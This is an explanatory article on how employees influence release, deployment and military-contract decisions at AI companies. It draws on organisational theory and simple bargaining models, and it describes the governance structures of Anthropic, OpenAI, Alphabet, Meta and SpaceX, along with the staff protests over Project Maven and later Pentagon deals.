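# How far staff can influence top-level decisions at AI companies

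## How people without formal authority influence decisions at the top

Upward influence occurs when people who lack the authority to make a decision change what their superiors decide. Sociologists, economists and management researchers have studied it in hospitals, prisons, factories and universities since the middle of the twentieth century. At companies that build large AI models, these people are mostly engineers and researchers, and they most often want to change decisions about releasing and deploying models. A release decision determines whether a model or feature becomes available to users. A deployment decision determines who may use a model, for what purposes and under what limits, including under government contracts. Executives and boards make both kinds of decision, so staff who want a different outcome have to influence them.

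### The terms, with one example

Suppose the chief executive of a software company has set a launch date for a chatbot that gives advice on medicines, and an engineer who tested it thinks it needs another month of work.

Voice means trying to change an organisation from within by speaking up, alone or together. An engineer who asks a manager for a delay is using voice, and so are forty colleagues who write jointly to the chief executive. Dissent is broader and covers any expressed disagreement with an organisation's decisions or policies, whether or not it changes them. A colleague who tells a meeting that the planned date is a mistake, with no hope of changing it, is dissenting. Exit means leaving the organisation or threatening to leave.

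Leverage is the loss that staff can impose on decision-makers by withdrawing work, leaving or speaking out. If only three people understand the code that calculates doses, they have leverage even when none of them is complaining. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. For example, an engineer becomes a whistleblower by sending failed dosage tests to a regulator, but not by merely finding the schedule too tight.

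These efforts count as upward influence only if the chief executive postpones the launch and would not have done so otherwise. If late servers would have delayed the launch anyway, the staff expressed their views but did not influence the decision. Showing that staff caused a decision is much harder than showing that they asked for it, and most disputes over who deserves credit for a reversal are about causation.

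*The Bases of Social Power*, a 1959 essay by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, defines one party's power over another as the most influence it could exert, and influence as that power in use. A group can therefore hold power for years without using it. The essay also allows for negative control, in which pressure moves its target in the opposite direction from the one intended. An example would be an executive who becomes more committed to a plan because staff attacked it in public.

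### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the subject much of its vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers can learn from either that something is wrong, but they also learn what it is from complaints.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman worried that exit, or leaving an organization, can weaken voice, or complaining to improve it. In the book's best-known example, a public school declines, and the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. These parents were also the best able to say exactly where the school had failed. Administrators notice that pupils are leaving but have no financial reason to respond, and they have lost their most useful critics. Hirschman drew the odd conclusion that a tight monopoly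 might serve better in such cases, because it would keep the demanding customers inside and complaining. Rulers have long understood this effect, and Hirschman noted that Latin American governments encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile. A company whose most worried researchers resign first may likewise have fewer people left who object.

In this scheme, loyalty keeps people in place long enough for them to speak. The idea fits customers better than employees, because a manager may take a complaint as a sign of disloyalty, which gives a loyal employee a reason to keep quiet. Exit and voice also don't always compete. In East Germany in 1989, growing emigration pushed people who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change, and Hirschman accepted in 1993 that the two had worked together there. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice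 and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money, which tipped the comparison against voice. In later reflections on the book, Hirschman argued that in some situations the sacrifice becomes a benefit, since people may find taking part in a cause worthwhile in itself.

The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published a game-theoretic version of the argument in 2017. *Taking Voice Seriously* examines it as one of two reworkings of Hirschman. In workplace terms, the game starts after the company has taken a benefit worth 1 from an employee. The employee can leave for an outside option worth E, stay and accept the loss for a payoff of 0, or speak up, which lowers their payoff by c. If the employee speaks up, the company either restores the benefit or refuses, and after a refusal the employee again chooses between leaving and staying. The company gains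 an extra V whenever the employee stays.

The model is solved by working backwards from the employee's response to a refusal. An employee with a poor outside option (E below 0) will stay, so a company that refuses keeps both the benefit, worth 1, and the employee, worth V. Giving way would leave it with only V, so it refuses however badly it needs the employee. If E is above 0, the employee leaves after a refusal, so the company gives way if V is greater than 1. Voice therefore works in this model only when the company depends on the employee and the employee has somewhere else to go.

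Under the same payoffs, employees who have better outside options are less likely to speak up. Speaking up successfully is worth 1 − c. If c is 0.3, that is 0.7, so an employee with an outside offer worth 0.5 complains first, while one with an offer worth 0.9 leaves without complaining.

Hirschman would have disputed part of this, because he argued that people with nowhere else to go complain more loudly and with more force. The game-theoretic model assumes that complaints do the company no harm, so the company ignores these people. The model's prediction is probably too pessimistic for staff who cannot leave, since they can still talk to journalists, slow their work or embarrass their employer.

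A further result is that there would be no protests if both sides knew all the values, because companies would avoid moves that staff could defeat and staff would not fight the rest. Open conflict occurs when the company misjudges the staff's outside options or the staff misjudge how much the company needs them. A record of visible disputes therefore leaves out the plans that executives quietly dropped because they expected staff to resist.

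### Where the power of subordinates comes from

Hirschman's scheme assumes that the organisation needs its members. Two older strands of organisation theory try to explain why it needs some more than others.

In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic argued that secretaries, hospital attendants, prison inmates and other people near the bottom of organisations get power from access to, and control over, persons, information and "instrumentalities", meaning roughly the equipment and resources that work requires. A doctor who visits a ward for an hour a day, for example, has to learn from attendants what happened in the other twenty-three. In Mechanic's account, power also depends on personal qualities, including skill, effort, interest and willingness to use power. Position matters too, including how long people have been there, how central their place is, how easily someone could replace them,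 and whether they form coalitions. Effort can bring power because a subordinate who takes over dull work that a superior would rather not do may, after some years, be the only person who knows how to do it.

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) examines the power of departments rather than individuals. It proposes that a department's power comes from a combination of how well it copes with uncertainty on behalf of others, how hard it is to replace, and how central its work is to everyone else's. Its example, quoted in KBManage's *Strategic Contingency*, is an engineering department that has power because it quickly repairs breakdowns that would otherwise disrupt several lines of work. A department that faces a great deal of uncertainty but handles it badly gains no power from it.

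The evidence for the strategic contingencies theory of power is respectable but rather narrow. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalled that his team started from the French sociologist Michel Crozier's suggestion that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty, and added ideas from Mechanic. They then tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, chosen because each had the same easily understood departments, and the results were clear. Hickson guessed that their paper became popular because it put the intuitively obvious into usable form. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory.

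The theory also compares departments with one another. An engineering group that always beats the marketing department in budget fights may still lose to the chief executive. The mechanism still applies to decisions at the top, but a company may be unable to do without its engineers as a group and still be able to do without any one of them. An individual can therefore use the group's power only if the others join in.

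### Why many concerns never reach the top

Staff with plenty of potential power often say nothing. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that strong forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems, and that the cause lies more in the organisation than in timid individuals. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter account of the same argument, attributes the silence to two causes. Managers fear negative feedback, and see it as less accurate and more threatening when it comes from below. Many managers also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that the top knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers build organisations with few ways to pass concerns upward, and staff conclude from what they see that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken expect the problem to be worse in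 tall hierarchies and under long-standing top teams. They also cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Silence misleads the people at the top as well, who may read it as consent.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) looks most closely at individual decisions. It draws on interviews with 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university, who worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The subjects people had kept to themselves included disagreement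 with company policies or decisions (22.5 percent) and ethical or fairness issues (20 percent).

Their reasons were mostly social. Thirty percent feared being labeled a "troublemaker" or something similar, 27.5 percent feared damaging a working relationship, 25 percent thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 percent feared retaliation. About a third mentioned their lack of experience, tenure or rank. In 26 of the 34 cases, the respondent believed colleagues knew of the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it.

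Milliken and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a person seen as a complainer loses trust, then the informal ties that bring information and cooperation, and then the ability to do the job well. If that is right, speaking up weakens the standing a person needs for later complaints to be taken seriously. The sample was small and made up of volunteers from MBA classes, so the percentages are weak evidence about any other workforce, including AI researchers, who may have better outside offers than most of these respondents did.

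In a review of research on issue selling, the attempt to get top managers to take up a strategic problem, Milliken and colleagues report that employees look for clues before they speak: whether top managers seem willing to listen, whether the culture is supportive, and how good their own relations with senior people are. Other studies in the review found that subordinates play down bad news when they report upward. Those who are ambitious or distrust their supervisor may do so most, though the evidence on this is inconsistent. These findings concern who speaks much more than whose argument then changes a decision, though a good relationship with senior managers could plausibly help with both.

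### When a threat works

Where staff do speak and executives refuse, what remains is a bargaining problem. A simple condition describes it. A decision-maker gives way when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that staff carry out their threat, L is the loss to the decision-maker if they do, and C is the cost of conceding. The p that matters is the decision-maker's estimate. A threat is credible when the other side expects staff to go through with it unless it gives way, and staff who fully intend to resign have no leverage over an executive who does not believe them.

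Suppose a company has a government contract worth $50 million in profit, and 200 engineers say they will leave unless the company drops it. Their departure would cost $400 million in delays and hiring, so the executives break even on keeping the contract if the chance of a walkout is 12.5 percent (50 / 400). If they put the chance at 10 percent, they expect to lose $40 million and keep the contract, but at 20 percent the expected loss is $80 million and they drop it.

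Small changes in the setting can reverse the result. If contractors could take over half the work, L falls to $200 million, and a 20 percent chance of a walkout is no longer enough. Staff who cannot win their whole demand may still win part of it. Suppose the company can keep the contract but forbid one contested use of its product, at a cost of $15 million. The 10 percent threat that failed before now succeeds, because the expected loss from a walkout is still $40 million.

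The condition also assumes that the engineers will stay if the company concedes. If there is still a chance q that they leave, the concession reduces the chance of losing them by only p − q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × L > C. With p at 20 percent and q at 10 percent, the company in the example refuses, because conceding would cost $50 million and save an expected $40 million.

This arithmetic leaves out much of what happens inside companies. Persuasion can lower C. An engineer who shows that a product gives dangerous advice may convince the chief executive that releasing it was a bad idea; C then drops to zero or below, and no threat is necessary. Shared values have a similar effect, since an executive who already has doubts may welcome a reason to act on them and might resent an ultimatum. Reputation also matters. An executive who yields once may expect more demands, which raises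 C, and nobody will believe the next threat from staff who failed to carry out an earlier one. It also matters who bears the loss L, since a founder with a majority of the votes can accept damage that a chief executive who answers to a nervous board cannot.

### How a protest grows or stalls

The value of p depends heavily on how many people join, and joining is risky for the first few. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled this situation by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter mostly used riots as the example but listed strikes among the applications, and expected untenured teachers to have higher strike thresholds than tenured ones.

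Suppose 100 employees are considering an open letter, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must sign before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 signs unprompted, and the person with threshold 1 then signs too. Those two signatures bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

The result changes if the employee whose threshold was 1 takes out a mortgage and now wants to see two names before signing. The person with threshold 0 still signs, but nobody is willing to sign second, so the letter ends with one name. The two workforces are almost identical, yet an outside observer would conclude that the first company was in revolt and the second had one unhappy employee.

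In general form, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by round t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins in the next round, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops at a share r for which F(r) = r. The fragility does not depend on the neat row of numbers from 0 to 99. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the rule settles at about four people. If it is 13, practically everyone joins. The average employee is equally willing in both cases.

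Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. A failed petition is weak evidence that staff are content. In the interviews on silence, most respondents thought that colleagues shared their concern, which suggests that this gap between private opinion and public action is common. A petition that nearly everyone signs is also poor evidence that they all felt strongly, because the last signers took almost no risk.

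The basic model takes people's thresholds as given and assumes nobody drops out, but real executives can dismiss the first signer or offer a concession halfway through. It also assumes people react only to what others have already done. In later models, people can tell one another in advance what it would take for them to join, and the outcome depends much less on one cautious person near the start. Organisers can apply this by keeping a letter private until it has, say, 200 names, so that the second signer isn't publicly exposed with only the first.

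### Six conditions for staff influence

Taken together, these theories imply that staff are more likely to change a decision under the following conditions.

1. Their skills are scarce. This follows from Mechanic and from Hickson and colleagues, and it raises L. The test is how quickly the company could hand the same work to other people.

2. They act together. Unity turns the replaceability of each person into the irreplaceability of the group, and in Granovetter's model it depends on a few people with low thresholds more than on average opinion.

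3. They have an outside option. A good offer elsewhere makes a threat to leave believable. It also tempts the most dissatisfied to go without a word, so one would expect it to help most when people use it jointly and before they resign.

4. The decision is divisible or reversible. Executives can then concede a clause, a delay or a single use and keep the rest, which lowers C. An all-or-nothing choice gives staff no cheap version of their demand to fall back on.

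5. They have allies at the top. A sympathetic director or senior executive can carry an argument past the managers who would have filtered it out, and can vote or decide where staff cannot.

6. The dispute is public. Publicity adds customers, recruits and regulators to the potential loss, and it lets hesitant colleagues see that others have joined. It can also raise C, because backing down in public costs an executive more than backing down in private, and this makes it the condition whose effect is hardest to predict.

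If a few easily replaced staff with no offers elsewhere still got their way, that would be evidence against the first three conditions. It would suggest that they had simply persuaded someone.

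## Who makes the final decision at AI developers

A threat to resign can work only if losing the employee would hurt someone who can change the decision or replace the person who makes it. A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what the company sells and to whom, or delegates those decisions to subordinates. Shareholders also vote on matters such as mergers and changes to the company's charter, but not on whether to release a model.

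Technology founders often keep control of shareholder votes through supervoting shares, which carry a larger portion of the votes than of the company's value. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) differ in who makes the final decision, and at some of them nobody can dismiss the chief executive against his will.

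### The founders' share at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, describes five classes of stock.

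The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no vote unless the law requires one. The only Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, which seven co-founders own. That share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

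That percentage stays fixed when Anthropic issues more stock. If A is the number of Class A votes, the Class F share has

A × 0.501 / 0.499 ≈ 1.004 × A

votes. With 10 billion Class A shares it has about 10.04 billion votes, and if the company sells another billion shares it has about 11.04 billion. Class A holders can never outvote it, even if they all agree.

Anthropic's founders had a practical reason to want supervoting shares. They had divided the company fairly evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so each had only a modest stake. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the seven together own about 10 percent, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price.

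Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how the LLC votes, so any four founders can control its vote, as the news site Protos pointed out. Since the founders' stakes are similar, four of them together own about 5.7 percent of the company (4/7 of 10 percent). All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. After doing so, four founders would own a little over 1 percent of the company and still control the LLC's vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one of the seven votes, so he needs the support of three other founders to win.

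Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If no majority forms, Founder LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which passes the decision to the other shareholders.

A founder can lose a place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving cause for removal, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The rules are more lenient about donating shares, and Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98 percent of them and keep a say. Founders can also name successors in a confidential, ranked list. If there are fewer than three eligible members for 90 days, the arrangement begins to end, and after another 450 days the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it.

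Seniority alone does not give anyone a place in this group. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental products team, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. But he has no say in how Founder LLC votes (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Someone in his position may have great influence over colleagues, but their formal influence is that of a senior employee.

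### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

The founders control the general vote, which fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, hold two of these. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the single Class T share and uses it to elect and remove the other four directors.

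If the chief executive wants to release a model and the four directors the Trust elected want to wait, their four votes out of seven are enough to order a delay or appoint a new chief executive. The founders cannot use their 50.1 percent to replace those directors, because it does not count in the election for those seats. If the four directors side with the chief executive and the trustees disagree, the trustees cannot stop the release or fire him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. They would have to replace directors and wait for the new board to act.

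That route is slow when a launch may be days away. It also depends on the trustees learning about the problem, since they have no part in daily management. When Anthropic filed its S-1, four of the five seats were occupied, by Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. If so, a researcher with a technical objection may have to explain a lot before a trustee can act on it. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors. KSL, in a Reuters report, identified them as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

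Employees other than the co-founders receive a fifth class of stock, Class E. It has no claim on profits and carries votes only on "certain limited matters", which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Anthropic had already said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would need their staff's support in a serious dispute with the Trust, which would give staff some bargaining power during the dispute but not a vote on releasing a model.

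### OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can remove them at any time. No founder has a voting majority. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 percent. New investment can shrink the Foundation's stake without affecting its right to choose the board.

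The Foundation can also intervene more directly through its Safety and Security Committee, which can require extra safeguards and halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but was only an observer on the company's board. Nearly all the other Foundation directors sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation, so in most disputes the people able to overrule the company's directors would largely have been those same directors.

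At Meta and SpaceX, and in a slightly different form at Alphabet, control comes from shares with ten votes each. If one holder owns a fraction f of the equity, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, the holder's part of the votes is

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

If a shareholder owns a fraction f of a company's shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, the shareholder has a majority of the votes when 10f > 1 − f. This happens when f is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. A stake of 9 percent gives 49.7 percent of the votes, and 10 percent gives 52.6 percent.

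Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5 percent of Meta in 2025. Under the formula, that stake gives him 60.9 percent of the votes, in line with the roughly 61 percent in the company's proxy statement that year. He is also chief executive and chairs the board, and the directors who could dismiss him hold their seats with his consent.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had roughly 52 percent of the votes in 2025, and neither had a majority alone. The formula does not fit Alphabet exactly because other people also own ten-vote shares and a third class of stock has no votes. Page and Brin no longer run the company. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board that they can replace if they agree, so Google's staff can, in principle, appeal to someone above him.

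Before SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes, according to regulatory filings. Power remained concentrated with Musk after SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026, according to The Straits Times. An xAI researcher who opposes a release that Musk wants cannot appeal to any shareholder or director who could overrule Musk.

### Why staff shares bring wealth but little control

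All of these companies pay technical staff partly in stock, which usually vests over several years, so employees earn it in instalments. If an engineer at Anthropic received 40,000 shares vesting monthly over four years and left after two and a half, the engineer would keep 25,000 vested shares and forfeit the other 15,000. At the offer price of $83, those would be worth about $2.1 million and $1.2 million respectively. Vested shares normally remain the employee's property, though OpenAI's exit papers once put them at risk for people who criticised the company.

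Employees who leave give up their unvested stock, which costs them more as the share price rises, unless another employer offers an equivalent grant. Vested stock makes leaving easier once they can sell it, because someone with $2 million in the bank can afford to resign over a principle. An employee whose stock keeps them quiet in their second year may therefore be able to make a believable threat to resign in their fifth.

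Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so many such companies hold tender offers, which are organised sales where staff can turn shares into cash. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In May 2025, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone with $5 million in shares could sell the full 20 percent, or $1 million, but the cap limited someone with $20 million to selling 10 percent, or $2 million.

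A stock market listing gradually removes this dependence on the employer. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to 365, but employees other than the co-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The engineer with 25,000 vested shares could have sold 2,500 of them for about $243,000 at that day's closing price. OpenAI may list as early as 2027. Until it does, its staff need the company to arrange their sales.

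The votes that come with this wealth are few. If Anthropic's staff together held 15 percent of all Class A shares, their part of the general vote would be

0.15 × 49.9 percent ≈ 7.5 percent

With 10 billion Class A shares, the engineer's 25,000 would amount to about one vote in 800,000. Even the staff bloc's 7.5 percent of the total vote could not change a result while four founders agree, because all Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent. If the founders were deadlocked, Founder LLC's votes would follow the Class A result, so a staff bloc with 15 percent of Class A would in effect have 15 percent of the total vote. Staff would also have about 15 percent of the general vote after the Class F share ended, though the Trust would normally still choose most of the directors.

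Alphabet's employees normally receive the class of stock that has no votes. At OpenAI, the Foundation picks the directors regardless of how many shares staff own. Stock may give employees at any of these companies independence, and therefore some leverage, but they would have to use it by speaking up or leaving.

### How a release decision passes through a company

Boards rarely decide on individual releases. Most of these decisions are made below board level, under published safety frameworks such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Safety Framework* of Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory). All three cover severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The table uses the versions published in the first half of 2025 and includes the powers that OpenAI's Foundation gained that October.

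| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Technical teams test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards | Technical teams test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards | Technical teams test whether the model is near a dangerous level of capability and write a safety case, an argument that release would be safe enough |
| Who recommends | Internal reviewers and sometimes outside experts comment on the reports | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff | The teams that wrote the safety case |
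| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leadership, which can accept or reject the panel's advice | A corporate review body, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can block | The board, which receives the decision and the reports before the company goes ahead | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The review body, and Google's top executives above it |
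| Where staff can object | An anonymous report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the officer is the problem | A formal procedure for raising concerns; staff can also ask for a summary of the tests and the panel's advice | The framework describes no separate channel |

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, was its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025, so both people with the final say on a release were also among the seven who direct the Class F share. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, putting more weight on regular risk reports. The new version also weakened an earlier promise to hold back models unilaterally if the company's safeguards fell short, which gives staff who object to a release a less definite promise to cite.

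Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model gives beginners useful help with a dangerous virus. The Safety Advisory Group reads a report with the tester's results and advises a month's delay to build better filters. The leadership disagrees and sets a launch date. The tester can ask for a summary of the group's advice and file a formal concern. If the Safety and Security Committee hears of the dispute and agrees with the group, it can stop the launch. If nobody tells the committee, or if it finds the leadership's reasons good enough, the launch goes ahead.

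Testers have their best chance to influence the decision at the start, when they write the report, because everyone above them relies on their results, much as the doctor in Mechanic's account relied on the ward attendants. An employee who designs a test, chooses what to measure or describes a borderline result can shape the decision without opposing anyone. A manager who shortens the testing period removes much of that influence.

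The formal channels for objections are narrow. Anthropic's channel covers breaches of its policy, and OpenAI's covers breaches and problems in how the company applies its framework. A chief executive who considers an alarming report and releases the model anyway may have followed every rule. Employees who disagree with that judgment can say so, but the frameworks don't oblige anyone to reconsider. The frameworks also don't cover most of the things that staff protest about, including military customers, rushed schedules and harms that fall below the thresholds. On these, staff have to rely on ordinary management channels or on pressure.

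### Whether concentrated control helps or hurts staff

Leaders with secure voting control can ignore objections. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who raised such issues at its annual meetings. Those activists owned voting stock and could put proposals on the ballot. Staff who share such concerns have even less formal power over Zuckerberg, but unlike the activists, they can stop working for him.

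The same security also frees leaders to give up revenue. Anthropic warned investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. It had already restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it has chosen not to build image and video generators so it can use its computing power for research and safety. Leaders who feared losing a shareholder vote might have found these choices harder. The choices are evidence that Anthropic's leaders can give up revenue, but not that they did so because staff asked.

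The condition for a successful threat, p × L > C, helps to show when each effect is larger. In the earlier example, dropping a contract costs $50 million, a walkout costs $400 million, and the executives give way once they put the chance of a walkout above 12.5 percent. A chief executive who answers to investors has two more things to worry about. Investors may punish him for dropping the contract, which adds an amount k to the cost of conceding. They may also punish him for losing his engineers, which adds an amount j to the cost of a walkout. The condition becomes

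p × (L + j) > C + k

Suppose k is worth $20 million to the chief executive and j is worth $100 million. The chance of a walkout now has to exceed 14 percent (70/500), so staff would do better under a founder whom investors cannot punish. If j is $300 million, a chance above 10 percent (70/700) is enough, and staff do better when investors have power. A founder's control therefore hurts staff most when investors fear losing the engineers more than losing the contract. That is plausible at AI companies, whose value depends heavily on a few researchers. OpenAI's investors had good reason to fear losing staff in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave.

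The model leaves out persuasion, which may depend as much on the number of people in control as on the size of their majority. Staff at Anthropic who want to change the founders' position have to convince four of seven people, several of whom work closely with them. Chris Olah leads interpretability research, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and Tom Brown is responsible for computing. Staff at SpaceX have to convince Musk. Someone who fails to convince one Anthropic founder can try another, but the founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020 and may support one another.

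An AI company has to pay its suppliers and creditors no matter who controls the votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and raised another $81.3 billion in the public offering, so it could pay for a short delay that its researchers wanted. A delay of a year or two would be much harder to afford, even if all seven founders voted for it.

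## Staff protests over military contracts at Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

Since the published safety frameworks leave out military customers, employees who object to a defence contract have to persuade or pressure the executives who sign it. Protests by Google's staff succeeded against one such contract in 2018 but failed against another in April 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI tightened an agreement with the Pentagon three days after reaching it, amid protests from staff, customers and outside critics. In each case, staff contested whether, and under what limits, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could use their company's AI.

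### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google signed its contract in September 2017 as part of cloud chief Diane Greene's push to win government customers, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The company worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that kept Google's name hidden. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives played the project down as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

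Employees who found out about Maven wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking that Google leave the project and announce that it would never build warfare technology. More than 3,100 had signed the letter by early April 2018, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The signers included dozens of senior engineers and made up "not quite 5%" of the workforce, according to Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018). About a dozen people resigned.

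On 1 June, Greene told a staff meeting that Google would not seek another contract when this one ended in March 2019. According to people who heard her remarks, she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that it would not choose to pursue Maven now (Gizmodo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. This is unusually direct evidence that staff caused a decision, because the executive responsible gave the backlash as the reason. Some of the backlash came from outside critics, but staff started it and accounted for most of the pressure.

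Google conceded less than the signers had asked for. They wanted the contract cancelled, but Google let the work run for another nine months. Greene could also present the outcome as an ordinary expiry. The Washington Times (2018) reported that she told staff it had always been an 18-month contract.

The second demand led to Google's AI principles, published the same month. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology, because much military software is neither a weapon nor a surveillance tool. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the principles still led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018.

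Google's staff changed their employer's decision but did not stop Maven, because the Pentagon found other suppliers. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* names Palantir and, until recently, Anthropic among the companies that worked on Maven afterwards.

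### Anthropic's refusal and the letter to two companies

Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to deploy on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract awarded in 2025. It did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms permitting "any lawful use". In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept them.

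Under "any lawful use" terms, the law sets the only limits, and it allows more than many people assume. For example, American agencies can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers. An AI model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals, which would amount to mass surveillance even if every purchase was legal.

Anthropic refused. The administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies. Hegseth claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude, even in work unrelated to defence. Turner notes that Hegseth later backed down.

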